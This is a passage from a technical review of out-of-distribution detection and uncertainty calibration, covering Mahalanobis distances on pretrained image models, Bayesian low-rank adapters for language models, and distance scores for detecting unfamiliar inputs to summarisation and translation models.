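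Fixed-length features also weaken several remedies. When inputs are scaled up, DUQ's scores and the plain Mahalanobis distance level off, as Mahalanobis++ does. CCU and ProoD keep their guarantees because they compute their weights from the pixels. Temperature scaling becomes slightly more useful, since dividing a bounded gap between logits by T lowers the maximum confidence. In the 768-feature example, however, the maximum is still 0.999 at a temperature of 4.

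Rocha and colleagues don't claim that values grow without bound in networks with normalization, but they expect transformers to extrapolate poorly because every transformer block contains an ordinary feed-forward network. A model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input without any of its values growing.

The limit of moving infinitely far from the training data has no meaning for text. A language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, so unfamiliar text differs in subject, style or language. Because there are finitely many texts up to a given length and the model's confidence is below 1 on each, its confidence has a maximum below 1, but it can still be 0.9999 on many of them.

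### Distance scores on pretrained image models

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned image models on CIFAR-100 that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories. The models included BiT, a large ResNet; ViT, a vision transformer; and MLP-Mixer, a network without attention or convolutions. They then measured how well two scores detected CIFAR-10 images, a near OOD task on which the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85.

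| Pretrained network | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| BiT, wider ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| ViT | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| ViT on top of a ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.813 | 0.888 |

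The Mahalanobis distance beats confidence on every network, but the choice of network matters at least as much as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the ViT reached an AUROC of 0.977 with plain confidence and 0.984 with the Mahalanobis distance. Plain confidence on the ViT beat Outlier Exposure on a network trained from scratch (0.961). Fort and colleagues also tried the reverse task themselves, with CIFAR-100 as the training set, by picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture. They estimated their own AUROC at 0.96.

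These results depend on pretraining data that covers the "unseen" classes. The CIFAR-10 classes are everyday things such as cats, trucks and ships, and ImageNet-21k contains labelled photographs of them, so they are out of distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. The two transformers have nearly the same accuracy, but the one pretrained with labels scored 0.931 and the one pretrained without them scored 0.888. Even the second was pretrained on a huge variety of photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would handle an object absent from pretraining.

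A similar problem affects the paper's result on the DNA test with ten known and 60 unfamiliar kinds of bacteria. A pretrained transformer raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.775, from 0.648 with an older network. Its pretraining data included the unlabelled validation set, with sequences from 60 other unfamiliar kinds of bacteria. None of these is among the 60 test kinds, but the transformer, unlike the older network, had learned from DNA outside its ten classes.

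Fort and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the transformer's features, using a few images from each CIFAR-10 class as known outliers, and scored inputs by the total probability of the CIFAR-100 classes. One image per class raised AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. Because the known outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, this is close to ordinary classification with 110 classes.

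CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, can detect outliers using only the names of the classes. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 images was 0.695 when it had only the CIFAR-100 names and 0.947 when it also had the CIFAR-10 names. For separating CIFAR-100 images from house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997. This takes almost no effort if someone can name the likely outliers in advance, but a deployed system usually encounters some that nobody listed.

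The Mahalanobis distance performs much worse on transformers without extra pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their 17 synthetic tests on two such DeiT III transformers, and the distance failed 14 tests on one and 16 on the other. It also does poorly on small networks trained from scratch. *MahaVar* reports an AUROC of only 0.669 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Its test sets differ from those of Fort and colleagues, so the comparison with their 0.955 is rough, but the test sets alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

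### Language models that choose from a fixed list

A language model can act as a classifier, for example by choosing one of four answers to a question. The probabilities it assigns to the answers then express its uncertainty, as in image classification. Researchers have tried most of the Bayesian remedies in this setting.

SNGP was an early example. Liu and colleagues found that on BERT it detected out-of-scope requests slightly better than an ensemble and was about as accurate and well calibrated. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that, unlike an ensemble, it can't capture the differences between separately trained solutions. BERT's pretraining on general text probably covered the subjects of the out-of-scope requests, so the BERT test has the same limitation as the CIFAR tests.

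Larger models usually undergo fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, put a Laplace approximation on only these adapter weights. For LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the approximation covers about 6 million adapter weights. A Kronecker-factored covariance would still need a 4,096 × 4,096 factor for each adapter matrix, as large as W₀, so they also compress that factor.

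The model was fine-tuned on six sets of commonsense questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The table gives the calibration error when a fifth of the training data is held out to choose the temperature or the prior variance.

| Method | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, medium | ARC, hard | ARC, easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.308 | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
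| Dropout, ten passes | 0.295 | 0.235 | 0.256 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Laplace, output-layer adapter only | 0.116 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.078 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Both Laplace versions beat temperature scaling on five of the six sets, usually by a small margin, and neither version is clearly better than the other. When Yang and colleagues used no held-out data and chose the prior variance by marginal likelihood, the all-adapter version did far better. On the small Winogrande set, its calibration error was 0.021, compared with 0.228 for the output layer alone and 0.312 for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage of treating all the adapters as uncertain may therefore come partly from how well the marginal likelihood sets the prior variance, but this is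 only a plausible explanation because the two experiments also stopped training at different points.

The all-adapter version of the Laplace approximation also helped on unfamiliar subjects. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, it reduced calibration error from 0.342 to 0.158 on computer science questions and from 0.352 to 0.247 on law questions. The output-layer version reduced these errors only to 0.303 and 0.336. Even with the all-adapter version, the model was badly overconfident about law, where it answered only 37% of the questions correctly.

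Fitting the approximation added 1–5% to memory use and about 10% to training time. The increase in training time was mainly because Yang and colleagues recomputed the curvature ten times, and they expect that computing it once would add about 1%.

### Newer adapters and a sceptical benchmark

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) question whether these tests show a need for Bayesian methods. They tested Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2 to 8 billion that also accept images. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian adapters at every model size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods helped when the training set was small, but all the methods came to perform similarly as it grew.

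They trace part of the problem to pretraining. On the hard ARC questions, the pretrained model was already 91.2% accurate, and fine-tuning raised this only to 91.8%, possibly because the model had seen the questions or similar material before. A test like this mostly measures calibration on what the model already knows and gives little evidence of how a Bayesian method handles missing knowledge. They therefore added tasks that pretraining is unlikely to cover. In one, the model sees the plot of a randomly generated function and has to choose its formula. Fine-tuning raised accuracy here from 67.3% to 96.6%.

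One of their tests comes close to the far OOD tests on images. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model questions about medical scans after adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 128 on the 0–255 brightness scale. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's predictions still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong. The Bayesian methods gave much higher uncertainty, but so did temperature scaling.

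The Bayesian methods had a clear advantage in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Most of them gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning, but the Laplace version did not. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature on it.

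Their memory and compute figures differ from those of Yang and colleagues because they measured prediction instead of training. The Laplace version needs the derivative of each logit with respect to the adapter weights for every input, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. Dropout, ensembles and the other sampling methods used little memory but ran the whole network ten times per input.

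Newer methods try to reduce this overhead or improve calibration. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the adapter a probability distribution modelled on a sparse Gaussian process. On models of 7 to 30 billion weights, it reports up to 84% lower calibration error than ordinary LoRA, with about 0.42 million extra weights and 20% more training overhead. Given Samplawski and colleagues' results, however, temperature scaling is the more important baseline. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) samples masks that switch off parts of the adapter, and averages over ten of them for each prediction.

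A variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) avoids the repeated passes through the network. In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) combine VBLL with a different adapter on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Prediction takes one pass through the network and several evaluations of the last layer, which take little compute. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on six benchmarks.

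Xiang and colleagues changed the adapter because LoRA tends to use only one of its directions. Stable rank measures this as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. A rank-8 adapter with singular values of 10 and seven 1s has a stable rank of 1.07, so it acts almost entirely along one direction. They argue that such an adapter maps different inputs to similar features, which is the feature collapse that spectral normalization is meant to prevent. Their adapter is a product UΛVᵀ in which the columns of U and V stay perpendicular and have length 1.

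The argument is less convincing for the whole network than for the adapter, because the features come from W₀ + BA, and W₀ still carries whatever distinctions pretraining produced. A narrow correction could leave most of those distinctions intact. VBLL's own limits also remain. For example, *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* points out that each logit has a Gaussian distribution, which cannot be skewed or have heavy tails.

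### Uncertainty about generated text

A model that writes a summary or translation chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. The probability it assigns to a text is the product of the token probabilities, so a 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 at each step has a total probability of only 0.12. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, and the probability is split between them. A low probability therefore doesn't mean that the answer is wrong.

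A full variational last layer is also impractical at this scale. With 4,096 features, each output class needs a covariance matrix with 16.8 million entries. A task with four possible answers would need 67 million entries, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need 537 billion, far more than the model's 7 billion weights.

The usual score for generated text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared it with Mahalanobis distances on PEGASUS, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged the final hidden vectors over all tokens to get one feature vector for the article and another for the generated summary. Summarisation has no classes, so they fitted a single Gaussian to each kind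 of vector. A relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to the large web corpus C4. The table gives AUROC for detecting other kinds of document.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories | Forum posts | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Distance, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
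| Relative distance, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Distance, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing at detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because the model was usually more confident about them than about BBC articles. Some of its summaries of CNN articles were just "All images are copyrighted". The distances detected these articles well and needed almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the hidden vectors they use.

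The same scores worked less consistently for a translation model that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch on English–French sentence pairs. The relative distance on the input reached an AUROC of 0.957 on passages from the Koran but 0.389 on legal text, where no score did much better than chance. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set (48.8% of words), which may be why it was hard to detect. Unlike PEGASUS, this model had no general pretraining that might have included the test material. The relative score does use outside data, however, because its second Gaussian is fitted to web translations.

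*Rainproof* (2022) argues against the single Gaussian because it found that a translation model's hidden vectors form several separate clusters, and their overall average can lie in a gap between them. An unfamiliar text whose features fall in that gap would then look more typical than the training data. Classifiers avoid much of this problem by using a separate average for each class, but generated text has no ready-made classes.

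A model can write a good summary of an article from another newspaper, so an unfamiliar document does not always lead to a bad summary. Ren and colleagues therefore combined perplexity with the distance score to decide when the model should decline to answer. Perplexity alone was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar documents, but adding the distance score worked much better on unfamiliar ones.

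Research on generated text and research on Bayesian adapters have developed largely separately. Yang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues tested their adapters only on questions with a fixed set of answers, while Lin and colleagues also tested theirs on language modelling and mathematical reasoning. Samplawski and colleagues note that the existing large comparison of uncertainty scores for generated text leaves out Bayesian methods, so it is unclear whether the gains on multiple-choice questions would carry over to longer answers.
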